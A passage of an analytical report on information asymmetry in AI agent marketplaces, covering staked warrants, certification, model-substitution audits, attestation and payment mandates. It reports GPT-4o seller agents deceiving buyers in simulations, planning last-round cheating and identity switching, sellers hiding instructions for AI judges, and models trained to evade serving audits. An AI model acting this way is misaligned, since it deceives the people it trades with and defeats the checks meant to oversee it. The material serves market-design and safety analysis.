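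Automatic exchange also worked well in Ng and Shen's simulated barter market, where a trader could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. Under one of the eight sets of rules they compared, traders could hand a deal to a neutral mediator, built into the simulation's software, which either exchanged both sides' goods together or cancelled the deal. Mediation resisted cheating better than the other rules, which included public reputation scores, formal complaints and contracts with a penalty worth twice the value of a traded unit. Ng and Shen then rewrote the saboteurs' instructions six times to find the most damaging attack, which reduced honest traders' gains by 13.3% but didn't stop trade. However, the mediator couldn't steal and all the goods were of equal quality, so the experiment tested only a remedy for moral hazard.

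### Warrants between AI agents

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tested warrants in a simulation called TruthMarketTwin, where buyers learned an item's true quality only after paying. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good item cost its seller 4 to make and was worth 12 to a buyer, while a bad one cost 2 and was worth 4. The platform set the price at 8 for anything advertised as good and 3 for anything advertised as bad. Once buyers knew the quality, they could rate the seller.

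In five runs, ratings were the only safeguard. In another five, sellers could also attach a warrant, which staked 8 on a claim that the item was good. A buyer could challenge the claim for a fee of 1 and collect the 8 if the item was bad.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a good item as good | 4 | 4 |
| Sells a bad item as bad | 1 | 1 |
| Sells a bad item as good | 6 | −4 |
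| Does the same with a warrant and loses the challenge | −2 | 3 |

If buyers successfully challenge a share *k* of false warranted claims, each false claim earns the seller 6 − 8*k* on average. That is less than the honest profit of 4 when *k* exceeds one quarter, which is also the threshold in the paper's game-theory appendix.

That threshold compares one item with another, but sellers also had a production budget of 18 per round, enough for four good items or nine bad ones. If stakes don't count against the budget, four honest sales earn 16 and nine deceptive ones earn 9 × (6 − 8*k*), which is less than 16 only when *k* is above about 53%. Buyers would have to catch more than half of the false claims to make honesty more profitable.

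The results were clearly better with warrants.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Good items sold as good | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Bad items sold as bad | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

Bad items made up 17.5% of those sold as good in the first market and 3.7% in the second. But it isn't clear that penalties caused the improvement. The paper reports a dishonest profit of 84, which is exactly what fourteen deceptive sales would earn at the full profit of 6, so this figure includes no lost stakes. The buyers' total also matches a market with no successful challenges. The remaining deceivers may have avoided warrants, the buyers may have failed to use them, or the totals may leave penalties out. The threat of penalties may have deterred the other sellers,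 whose instructions stated what they would lose if a challenge succeeded.

Sellers also didn't need to offer warrants, because buyers had more than enough money to buy every item on sale and did so in every run. A seller who cared only about profit would therefore have cheated without a warrant and kept the 6, as noted in the paper's appendix. Warrants separate good sellers from bad ones only if buyers refuse unwarranted claims of good quality. Honest sellers then have to offer a warrant, and deceivers can't afford to. If warrants didn't exist, equally sceptical buyers would refuse every claim of good quality, and only bad items would sell, as in Akerlof's market. TruthMarketTwin therefore shows GPT-4o sellers behaving better under different rules, but it doesn't show warrants preventing a market from unravelling.

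The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the ratings-only runs used to study sellers' intentions, sellers offered 131.6 bad items as good per run, nearly three times the number in the main comparison.

### Plans to cheat at the end

In every round, the researchers also asked each seller in the ratings-only market whether it would switch to bad goods if the market were about to close and delete its ratings. Every seller said yes every time. This shows that GPT-4o understood the last-sale problem, not that every seller cheated, because the question was hypothetical and the sellers had been told to care only about profit. In 63% of answers, sellers said they would also take a new identity to escape bad ratings, and they actually did so about 11 times per run. A stake works against both tactics because the seller can lose it on the last sale or under a new name.

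In further runs, sellers could message one another and received a notice about business conditions.

| Notice to sellers | Bad items sold as good, ratings only | With warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Urgent debts | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| A price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Even without warrants, sellers cheated less in these runs than they did with warrants in the main comparison. The design does not explain this, though the messages between sellers may have had some effect.

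Warrants did little after the price-war notice, which warned that competitors had cut prices by 18% to 25%. The paper attributes this to thinner margins, but the platform set the prices, so nobody's margin had changed. Even a real price cut would not change the one-quarter threshold, because it would reduce the profit on an honest sale and a deceptive one by the same amount. GPT-4o may have associated price wars with cutting corners. The result could also be chance, since the number of deceptive sales varied widely between the five runs.

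### Warrants with human buyers

*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 250 people, in which staked claims (warrants) limited deceptive strategies and promoted honesty. TruthMarketTwin repeats the design with AI buyers, but Mehta worked on both studies, so the second isn't an independent check on the first.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* describes the sellers in that experiment as language models. But *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper by the same four researchers, describes what appears to be the same experiment with seven scripted programs as sellers, including one that always cheated, one that always sold good items under warrant, and one that was honest until the last round. If these were the sellers, the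 experiment shows how people respond to warrants but not how AI sellers do.

In a seven-round game, people first bought a product about 3.3 rounds earlier if it had a warrant. This suggests that a stake can substitute for the track record that a new seller lacks.

Buyers were nevertheless worse off in the market with warrants, and total sales were 11.4% lower. A warrant raised the price from 10 to 12, and buyers had no extra money to spend. A good item was worth 14 and a bad one 6, so without a warrant a buyer gained 4 on a good item and lost 4 on a bad one. With a warrant, the buyer gained 2 either way, before any challenge fee, because a bad item came with a payout of 8. The warranted item was the better choice unless the buyer was at least 75% sure that the seller without a warrant was honest.

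The stake was also too small under the working paper's own rule that it should exceed a deceiver's profit on the sale. At a price of 12 and a cost of 2, a deceiver made 10 and still kept 2 after losing the stake of 8. An honest seller with a warrant made 6, so cheating under warrant was less profitable than honesty only if buyers challenged more than half of the false claims. The draft states that false claims fell when sellers could offer warrants, with a note that this still needed statistical testing.

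### What an honest seller has to lock up

Both experiments used a judge who was always right, and neither charged honest sellers for locking up their money. The two-quality market shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose every item described as good carries a warrant and sells for 1,000, so that an honest seller makes 200 and a deceiver makes 900 before penalties. Suppose also that the stake stays locked for 30 days and that borrowing costs 10% a year. Every deceiver will stay out only if the expected loss from the stake is at least 900 per deceptive sale.

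| Cheated buyers who prove their case | Stake needed | Cost of locking it up | Honest sales that can wrongly lose the stake before profit is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 74 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 4 | 3,600 | 30 | 4.7% |
| 1 in 2 | 1,800 | 15 | 10.3% |
| 9 in 10 | 1,000 | 8 | 19.2% |

When deception is hard to prove, a platform can compensate by requiring a larger stake, but honest sellers then pay more to borrow and lose more each time a dispute is wrongly decided against them. A seller with ten sales a day would have 300 stakes locked at once. Those stakes would total 300,000 if nearly all cheated buyers could prove their case, and 2.7 million if only one in ten could. Few small sellers could raise the larger sum. Whoever holds it would also be tempted to keep it, since a platform charging 4% would need more than 18 years to earn as much from that seller's sales.

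A single deposit for each identity is much cheaper than a warrant for each claim, because it covers every sale the seller makes. But a deceiver who makes 100 sales before the platform closes the account loses only a hundredth of the deposit per sale. A warrant puts a new stake at risk with every claim, so a deceiver can't reduce the loss per sale by selling faster.

### Buyers who make false challenges

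Warrants also give buyers a reason to lie. In TruthMarketTwin, a challenge costs 1 and pays 8 if it succeeds, so a buyer would profit on average from challenging a good item if the judge wrongly agreed more than one time in eight. Some of the human buyers challenged true claims in the hope of a payout, but their judge never made mistakes, so they only lost the fee. A buying agent could challenge every purchase.

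Refunds on digital goods create a similar temptation, because the buyer can keep a copy. A buyer who pays 840 for a good dataset worth 1,000 to them gains 160 by dealing honestly, but 1,000 if they get a refund by making a false complaint.

A platform can make false challenges less attractive by paying buyers no more than they lost. Suppose the stake is 9,000 and the judge wrongly upholds 2% of false challenges. If the buyer receives the whole stake, the challenge fee has to exceed 180 to make lying unprofitable. If the platform caps the payout at 800, the buyer's loss on a bad item bought for 1,000, a fee above 16 is enough. The other 8,200 should go to someone other than the platform, which would otherwise profit from ruling against honest sellers. In the working paper's design, the platform keeps the challenge fees as an incentive to adopt warrants, so it would earn more when there are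 more disputes.

### Who decides that a claim was false

The cheapest way to settle whether a seller gets paid is to have software apply a rule. A program can hold the buyer's payment, release it when the seller's code passes tests that both sides agreed on beforehand, and return it if nothing arrives by a deadline. The tests have to measure what the buyer wants, because a program that checks only whether a report has arrived will release the payment even if the report is gibberish.

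Where no such test exists, automatic release to the seller usually depends on the buyer not objecting within a set period, such as three days. This favours sellers if buying agents check badly, as they did in Wang and colleagues' simulated market. If the money went back to buyers who didn't object, they could keep good work without paying for it.

For computing work, a validator can run the job again and compare the results. ERC-8004's unused validation registry could record such checks. Suppose a careful job costs the seller 20 in computing time and a careless one costs 1. If a validator repeats one job in 20, chosen at random, and always spots a careless one, a stake of just over 380 removes the gain from cheating. The checks add 1 to the average cost of a job.

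Checking a seller's work by repeating the job is harder with language models because they can give different answers to the same request. A validator has to allow for some difference, and a seller may be able to substitute a cheaper model whose answers fall within that allowance. At best, repeating the job shows that the seller ran the promised program, which may still be a poor one.

A platform can instead measure the output itself. *LLM eBay* (2026) simulates a market where 50 providers sell fine-tuned language models to 500 buyers. 40% of the providers misdescribe their models' style, and the platform checks what each model produces. One comparison market makes the same checks but pays providers a flat price, to test whether checking alone deters false claims. The platform's measurements contain random errors that providers can't influence. Real providers would try to influence the measurements,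 and the soundness of a legal opinion is much harder to measure than a writing style.

Disputes that need judgement usually go to people. Taobao, which handles millions of disputes a year, sends some of them to juries of ordinary users, and the Chinese delivery service Meituan also lets users decide complaints. Users can easily tell from a photograph that a seller sent the wrong jacket, but few could assess a security audit. Human judgement is also expensive for small sales. An arbitrator who earns $40 an hour and spends half an hour on a case costs $20, about the average price of an item in Anthropic's Project Deal.

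A platform that decides disputes between its users also writes the rules it applies. Lin examined the changes to Taobao's rules in 2021 and found that 132 of 135 published revisions passed after a single round of public comment, with most rounds lasting eight days. Akerlof warned about this kind of concentrated power, and sellers who depend on the platform for their income can't easily leave.

AI judges would be cheap enough for a $20 dispute and could read the full record of what the seller promised. But a seller who knows which model will judge the case can test bad work on it privately until a version passes. The seller can also hide instructions to the judge in the work, a trick that worked on the weaker buying agents in the Magentic Marketplace trials. Using several models as judges or allowing a paid appeal to a human would make both tricks harder.

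The judge's mistakes would also matter more as complaints became easier to make. Suppose half of cheated buyers complain and an AI judge upholds 80% of valid complaints. Then *k* is 0.4, and the two-quality market needs a stake of 2,250. If the judge also upholds 5% of false complaints, and one honest sale in ten attracts one, an honest seller loses an average of about 11 per sale. If buying agents complain about every purchase, the loss rises to about 113, more than half of the honest profit of 200. The simulations with AI traders don't show how often real judges would err, because TruthMarketTwin's software had access to the true quality of every item and Ng and Shen's mediator carried out the trades itself.

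### Work that nobody can check

Warrants are weakest for credence goods. If only one misled buyer in 100 ever finds out, the stake on a sale of 1,000 has to be 90,000. Locking that up for 30 days costs about 740, nearly four times the honest profit. Faults may also take much longer than a month to appear, and locking up even a stake of 1,800 for a year costs 180, which leaves an honest seller almost no profit. Liability brought every customer back to Erlei and Meub's credence-goods market, but the software there made under-treatment impossible.

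Sellers of such work can stake money on the parts that a buyer can check. A research agent could guarantee that every source it cites exists and contains the quoted passage. A security auditor could guarantee that it ran a named set of tests and supplied the complete logs. A deceiver would have to do at least that much work, which raises *c*, the cost of a bad item, and reduces the profit from cheating. The buyer still can't tell whether the auditor chose the right tests or understood the results.

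## Certification, testing and attestation

A staked claim protects buyers only if some of them later find out that it was false. A test before the sale doesn't depend on that, so it is attractive for work that buyers can't judge afterwards. A certifier tests a seller and vouches for the result. In the deceiver's account, certification lowers the price *p*, because buyers pay less to a seller without a certificate. If buyers in the two-quality market assume the worst about uncertified sellers, they pay them at most 200 instead of 840. The profit on a bad item then drops from 740 to at most 100, which is no more than the seller would make by describing it honestly.

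### A test that costs bad sellers more

In Michael Spence's 1973 signalling model, a degree can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing. A test for AI agents could work the same way.

Suppose sellers in the two-quality market offer services. A good job costs the seller 800 and is worth 1,000 to the buyer, while a bad job costs 100 and is worth 200. A certifier charges 900 for each attempt at its test and allows unlimited attempts. A certificate covers ten sales.

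| | Good seller | Bad seller |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing each attempt | 90% | 10% |
| Average fees paid before passing | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Extra profit on ten sales with a certificate | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Net result | gains 1,000 | loses 1,000 |

Only good sellers take the test, so buyers can believe the certificate. But if the certificate covered 100 sales, it would be worth 80,000 to a bad seller, who would pay 9,000 for it. The certifier could raise the fee tenfold to deter bad sellers, but then good sellers with few customers couldn't afford it.

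The pass rates matter as much as the fee. A certificate is worth four times as much to a bad seller as to a good one, so good sellers have to be more than four times as likely to pass for a fee to separate the two. If bad sellers passed a quarter of the time, no fee would work, because it would have to be above 2,000 to keep them out and below 1,800 to let good sellers in.

Buyers can also screen sellers themselves, without a certifier, as insurers screen customers in Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's 1976 model. A buying agent with a check that works could offer a seller a choice between 150 in advance and 950 if the work passes. If good work passes 95% of the time and bad work 10%, the conditional offer is worth about 903 to a good seller, which is more than the seller's cost of 800. It is worth only 95 to a bad seller, who takes the 150 instead.

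### Good sellers without a certificate

Certification can hurt good sellers who remain uncertified. In a market with 80 good items and 20 bad ones, everything sells without certificates and trade creates 18,000 of value. Suppose 60 of the good sellers get certified at a cost of 50 per item, while the other 20 sell too little to justify the fee. Half of the uncertified items are now bad, so buyers offer at most 600 for them and the 20 uncertified good sellers leave. The value created by trade falls to 14,000, and the certificates cost another 3,000.

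Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find a similar effect in their model, where certification can make the uncertified market collapse. Most of the harm comes from that collapse rather than from the cost of certifying. If more than a quarter of the items had been bad, the good sellers would have left before certification was introduced, and the same certificates would have brought many of them back.

### What an agent's listing leaves out

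Agents mostly find one another through listings that give no evidence of quality. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), published in 2024, lets an agent call outside tools, and each tool's listing gives its name, a description and the format of its inputs and outputs. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents hand work to one another, and each agent has an "agent card" that lists its skills.

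Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that neither listing format has fields for how often the results are correct, which tasks cause trouble, what evidence supports a claim, or when the claim should expire. A reliable agent and an unreliable one can therefore publish identical listings.

Mittal gives the example of a planning agent that hires another agent to summarise a contract's indemnification clauses, which set out who compensates whom. The hired agent runs on a cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but mixes up the parties. It returns the summary with no error message, and the planner copies the mistake into its final document. Mittal calls such failures "confident-wrong." The agent isn't lying, because it has no better information about its own ability. Asking a few more agents may not help much, since models with similar training tend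 to make the same mistakes.

The comparison with Akerlof's market, where sellers know the quality of their goods, is less exact here than Mittal suggests. His formal model assumes that each provider knows its own type, but an agent can be wrong about its own ability. Its operator may still know that it chose a cheap AI model, and Mittal's formal model shows why it might do so. If providers can make claims for free and nobody checks them, a provider that pays to become reliable earns no more than one that doesn't, so none pays.

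A provider can also replace the model behind a listing overnight without changing the listing. Errors accumulate when agents pass work along a chain. If three agents in a row are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). The figure would be 55% if the errors never coincided and 85% if they always did. A check that caught and corrected half the errors at each step would raise the 61% to about 79%.

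### Evidence, test tasks and expiry dates

Mittal proposes a layer of software on top of the existing protocols, through which agents would state how well they perform a skill instead of just listing it. An agent might state that it summarises indemnification clauses correctly about 91% of the time, on a named benchmark of a given size and date, with lower accuracy beyond about 8,000 tokens. The claim would include the version of the underlying model and expire after 30 days, or as soon as the provider changed the model.

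Buyers could test an agent with tasks whose answers they already know. A third party could also test the agent once and publish a signed attestation, so that each buyer would not have to repeat the test. Buyers' later results with the agent would feed into a reputation score.

Certification separates good providers from bad ones only if sustaining a false claim costs a bad provider more than the claim earns. Let *g* be the gain from being taken for a good provider, *c*<sub>H</sub> the cost of certification to a good provider, and *c* the extra cost to a bad one. Good providers get certified if *c*<sub>H</sub> ≤ *g*, and bad ones do not if *c*<sub>H</sub> + *c* > *g*. In the test with a fee of 900, *g* is 800 per sale, *c*<sub>H</sub> is 100 and *c* is 800, so both conditions hold.

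An operator that can choose between careful and careless work also needs a reason to be careful. In Mittal's model, the extra cost of careful work can be no more than *g* − *c*<sub>H</sub>. In the example both amounts are 700, so the operator would be indifferent. Reducing the fee to 850 would make careful work slightly more profitable and still keep bad sellers away.

Mittal's paper is analysis and reports no experiment. Its small simulation only illustrates his assumptions, because it uses no language models and Mittal chose each provider's reliability himself. He accepts that the remedy fails where nobody can build a convincing test or where sellers can discard their identities.

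### The website seals that pointed the wrong way

Online shops began displaying trust seals in the late 1990s. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one. For an independent measure of how sites behaved, he used data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave a fresh email address to every sign-up form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

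Edelman compared about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of two certifiers.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

TRUSTe was the best-known certifier, and the sites it certified were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites. A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. In this case, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor would have trusted a site slightly less for displaying it.

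Sites with forms and downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, and they may also be more likely to want a seal. When Edelman looked only at such sites, the difference was smaller but still statistically significant. But the result rests on only 50 untrustworthy sites with seals. Of all 1,554 sites that TRUSTe had certified in January 2006, including less popular ones, 3.4% were untrustworthy.

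TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that all the others had to change something first. That may be true, but it doesn't refute Edelman, because if dubious sites are more eager to apply, a certifier can reject some of them and still certify a worse group than average. A fairer objection is that the seal covered privacy policies, not spam or spyware, although many visitors probably took it as a general sign of honesty.

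Dubious sites could get the seal because TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. Some of its rules only repeated what the law or the card networks already required. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a change by the site, an on-site audit or the loss of a seal. According to one source Edelman cites, TRUSTe revoked two seals in ten years.

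The sites holding the seal also got worse over time. None of the 28 sites with a seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% two years later and 3.4% in 2006. Edelman suggests that trustworthy early sites gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could then exploit because users were slow to notice the change. He judged the earlier sites by their later behaviour, so the trend is only approximate.

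BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the usual rate, but these numbers are too small to prove that its seal was informative. Close examination was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

### What a certifier gains by revealing little

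TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year for a seal and, as Edelman notes, earned no such fee from sites it refused. A certifier paid this way has a short-term reason to be lenient. Even an honest certifier may prefer to reveal very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

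Suppose 30 sellers offer digital files that cost nothing to copy. Ten files are worth 200 to a buyer, ten are worth 600 and ten 1,000. A certifier charges the same fee to every seller who uses it. If it publishes each file's exact value, it can earn at most 8,000, by charging 400 to the sellers of the better 20 files.

Now suppose the certifier attests only that a file is worth at least 200. Every file qualifies, and a certified file sells for the average value, 600. Buyers assume that a file without a certificate is worth 200, so each of the 30 sellers will pay 400 for a certificate. The certifier earns 12,000, which is two thirds of the files' total value, and buyers still can't tell the best files from the worst.

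*Coarse Grades* gives real examples of certifiers that reveal little. The product certifier Underwriters Laboratories typically keeps exact test results confidential and publishes only a pass. The voluntary Energy Star label shows that an appliance meets a standard, while a mandatory US label gives its actual energy use.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they know. Consistent with this, the competing firms that graded baseball cards gave detailed grades instead of a bare pass. A certifier that reveals only part of what it knows can still be useful. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier gives sellers more reason to provide quality, though quality stays below the level that fully informed buyers would get.

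### A certificate that comes with insurance

Companies can already buy certification for their agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. It has 51 requirements, including human oversight and running code in isolation (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*). Lovable, which lets people build software with AI, had its certificate by August 2026. BlackLine, a financial software company, followed in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The accountants' body AICPA has also joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

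*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process from the point of view of Schellman, one of the scheme's auditors. AIUC first looks for gaps in the applicant's safeguards and helps close them. It then tests the agent for hallucinations, data leaks, unsafe actions and vulnerability to planted instructions. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, and AIUC retests the agent every quarter.

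In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a security executive, argues that the certification involves several conflicts of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The applicant decides which of its agents to submit and picks the auditor, so auditors have a reason to be easy to work with. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which inflated their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis partly because the companies they rated paid them.

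Insurance, however, could give AIUC a reason to be strict. If a certified agent fails in one of the ways that AIUC-1 guards against, a policy backed by Lloyd's of London covers the agent's customers. Kvist, one of AIUC's founders, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk." TRUSTe, which stated in its terms that users should not rely on its seal, had no such incentive. The strength of AIUC's incentive depends on how much of each loss it bears itself rather than passing to other insurers.

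It also depends on what the policy covers. AIUC-1 is mainly about safety and security, so a certified research agent could keep its customers' data safe and still sell them poor reports. Repeating Edelman's comparison with certified and uncertified agents would show whether the certificate attracts better or worse sellers, but nobody seems to have done this.

Some other new certificates have even less to do with the quality of an agent's work. The Linux Foundation (2026) has taken on the Agent Name Service, which verifies an agent's identity with the same kind of certificate that websites use. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) offers an MCP certificate that tests engineers' knowledge of the protocol.

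### Passing the test and then changing the model

An agent's operator can pass a test with an expensive model and then serve customers with a cheap one. This kind of substitution is harder with a graded baseball card, which stays sealed in plastic.

Model providers face the same temptation when they sell access to a named model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how a provider could bill for one model while secretly running another. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) looks at gateways, services that pass requests on to many companies' models, and cites measurements of undisclosed downgrades and switches. Some of these may be configuration mistakes or attempts to save money rather than fraud, but the buyer still gets the weaker model.

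A buyer can catch a complete swap fairly easily. Suppose the good model answers 92% of tasks correctly and the cheap one 55%, as in Mittal's simulation. A buyer who sends six tasks with known answers, and objects if two or more come back wrong, will catch the swap 84% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest seller 8% of the time.

If the seller swaps the model on only one request in ten, overall accuracy falls to 88.3%. The buyer needs roughly 280 test tasks to have an 80% chance of noticing while accusing at most 10% of honest sellers. If the seller swaps on one request in 100, the buyer needs about 25,000. Rarer swaps also do buyers less harm, but *API-TAIL* (2026) treats small swap rates as the case that matters economically, because the provider saves money and leaves most answers untouched. A seller could do more damage at the same rate by using the cheaper model only on work that buyers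 can't check.

Auditors can check which model a provider is running by looking for statistical patterns in its text instead of grading its answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes a method that asks for random output, because the pattern of that output differs from model to model. But it also cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass such checks. Audits can also wrongly flag honest providers, because they run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* accepts an audit only if it wrongly flags each honest provider at most 10% of the time, which would still be a high rate for a platform that closed accounts based on one audit.

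### Test tasks and paid work

A seller that can recognise a test can use its best model for the test and a cheaper one for everything else. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* lists this among the ways a dishonest provider can cheat. Questions from a public benchmark and requests that always come from the certifier's account are easy to recognise.

Buyers can make tests harder to spot by hiding them among real orders. An old job works well as a test if somebody has since confirmed the right answer. If one order in 20 is a test, the buyer's costs rise by about 5%. A platform could spread that cost over all its buyers and send the tests from many different accounts.

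Even an honestly reported score may be a poor guide to paid work. Suppose Mittal's agent that scores 91% on contracts of up to 8,000 tokens gets only 60% of longer ones right. A buyer whose contracts are half short and half long would receive correct work about 75% of the time. A benchmark with fixed answers also leaves out unclear instructions, missing documents and clients who change their minds, all of which can come up in paid work.

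### What a signed test log proves

Mittal wants certifiers to act more like notaries than judges, publishing a signed record of the tasks, answers and settings so that anyone could repeat the test. These records would go into a public log that nobody could edit without detection. Browser makers faced a similar problem with the authorities that vouch for websites, and public logs made it possible to detect certificates those authorities should not have issued.

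If the signature is valid and a repeat run gives similar results, a buyer has good reason to believe that the certifier didn't invent the score. But the buyer can't tell from the log whether the tasks resemble their own work, or whether the agent had already seen them in training. Repeatable tests make prior exposure more likely, because anybody can train an agent on a published test. A certifier could use new tasks each time and publish them only afterwards, although writing new ones costs money.

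The log may also leave out failed attempts. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 80% and each test has 50 tasks. If its operator runs 20 tests and publishes only the best score, that score will average about 90%. Requiring certifiers to register each test before it starts would prevent this, unless the operator can practise elsewhere on similar tasks.

Mittal suggests that certifiers post a bond, much as sellers can stake money on their claims, and that buyers compare each certifier's scores with their own results. He concedes that a certifier and a seller can still profit from colluding until buyers have seen enough results. Buyers of credence goods may never see those results, so a second auditor would have to repeat some of the tests to expose a dishonest certifier.

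### What hardware attestation proves

Hardware attestation is the closest equivalent to the card grader's plastic seal. Some processors contain a secret key that the manufacturer installed. When a program starts in a protected part of such a chip, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with that key. If the fingerprint covers the model's files, changing even one number in the model changes the fingerprint.

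The buyer compares the signed fingerprint with the one in the agent's test log. If they match, the software that passed the test is running on that chip. The buyer also needs an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected program, because otherwise the seller could show the chip's signature but answer from another machine. With both in place, the seller can't swap the model for even one request without changing the fingerprint or breaking the chip's protection.

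Hardware attestation lets buyers check the fingerprint of the software an agent is running. Bad software can have a valid fingerprint too, so how much buyers learn about quality depends on how well that software was tested. The fingerprint also doesn't cover anything the program receives while it runs, such as web pages, data from databases and later instructions from the operator. Buyers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and an operator with physical access to the machine may be able to bypass the protection.

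Attestation is least useful when the selling agent rents its model from another company. The seller's chip can prove only that the agent sent a request to that company, not which model answered it. The company would have to attest to its own model, and any gateway between them would have to pass that proof on. Every update would also change the model's fingerprint, so a seller would have to repeat the test or keep offering an older model. A provider that improves its model monthly might need a new certificate each time, which a large vendor can afford much more easily than someone selling a few reports.

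## Payment protocols, platforms and who bears the loss

Payment protocols mostly give sellers information about buyers, unlike tests and attestation, which help buyers assess sellers. A supplier that receives an order from an agent often can't tell whether the agent is genuine, acting within its limits or impersonating a customer, as PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) points out. Companies have made progress on that problem since 2025, but most of their progress does little to help a buyer who can't judge the goods.

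An example shows where the protection stops. Suppose a small property firm will pay up to 900 for a dataset of local rents, and its buying agent finds a selling agent that offers one for 840.

### Finding the seller

The buying agent might find the seller through its A2A agent card, or find the dataset listed as an MCP tool. The two agents can then discuss coverage, format and price over A2A. MCP suits simpler purchases, in which the buyer sends a fixed request to a tool and gets a result.

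A secure web connection proves that the buying agent is talking to whoever controls the seller's web address. An A2A seller can also sign its card, which shows that nobody has altered it. Neither the connection nor the signature shows that the rents in the dataset are real, and the listing formats have no field for reliability.

A seller's identity is only as safe as its access tokens, the digital passes that let an agent into a service. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) rates A2A as vulnerable because it sets no limit on how long a token lasts. A thief with an old token might be able to sell under an honest seller's name and benefit from its record. The rating is based on A2A's design, since the study's experiments attacked two other protocols.

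### Authorising the purchase

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments working group, which is building on AP2. AP2's current version, 0.2, relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a principal has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money.

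If the firm's owner is available, she sees the final order and signs both mandates herself. In an agent marketplace she usually won't be. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out a second procedure for that case:

1. The buying agent drafts limits for the purchase. The owner approves and signs them on a screen that runs ordinary code, with no language model involved. These are the "open" mandates.
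2. The open checkout mandate can list the acceptable items and sellers. The open payment mandate can set a price range, a means of payment and a total budget. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The seller signs the final order.
4. The buying agent signs two "closed" mandates for that order. A digital fingerprint ties them to it, so nobody can change the order afterwards without detection.
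5. The company that holds the firm's payment details checks the payment against the owner's limits, and the seller checks the items. Both must use ordinary code for this.
6. The seller and the payment processor return signed receipts.

These records are good evidence of who authorised the payment, for which item and up to what amount. But the standard check on items compares only identifiers and quantities. If the mandate and the order list the same item number, the check passes whether the file contains this year's rents or random numbers. The seller is also the only party that checks the items at the time of sale, because the payment companies receive only the payment mandate.

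Developers can add new limits to AP2, as long as they specify exactly how a program should check them. A minimum number of addresses could work if a program can count them before payment, but a requirement that the rents be accurate could work only if somebody had a reliable set of rents to compare them with.

AP2's most useful feature against lemons may be the seller's signature on the order. The protocol doesn't fix what an order contains, so a seller could include a precise description, such as "5,000 listings collected in October 2026", and could not later deny having promised it. For faults that the buyer can find, this would raise *k*, the chance that a cheated buyer can prove the deception. The sample order in the documentation has a title, a price and a returns policy, but no detailed description.

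AP2 also doesn't cover purchases that one buying agent delegates to another. If the firm's agent hires a research agent to choose and buy the dataset, version 0.2 has no standard way for the first agent to pass part of the mandate to the second. Agents in an open marketplace would probably hire one another often.

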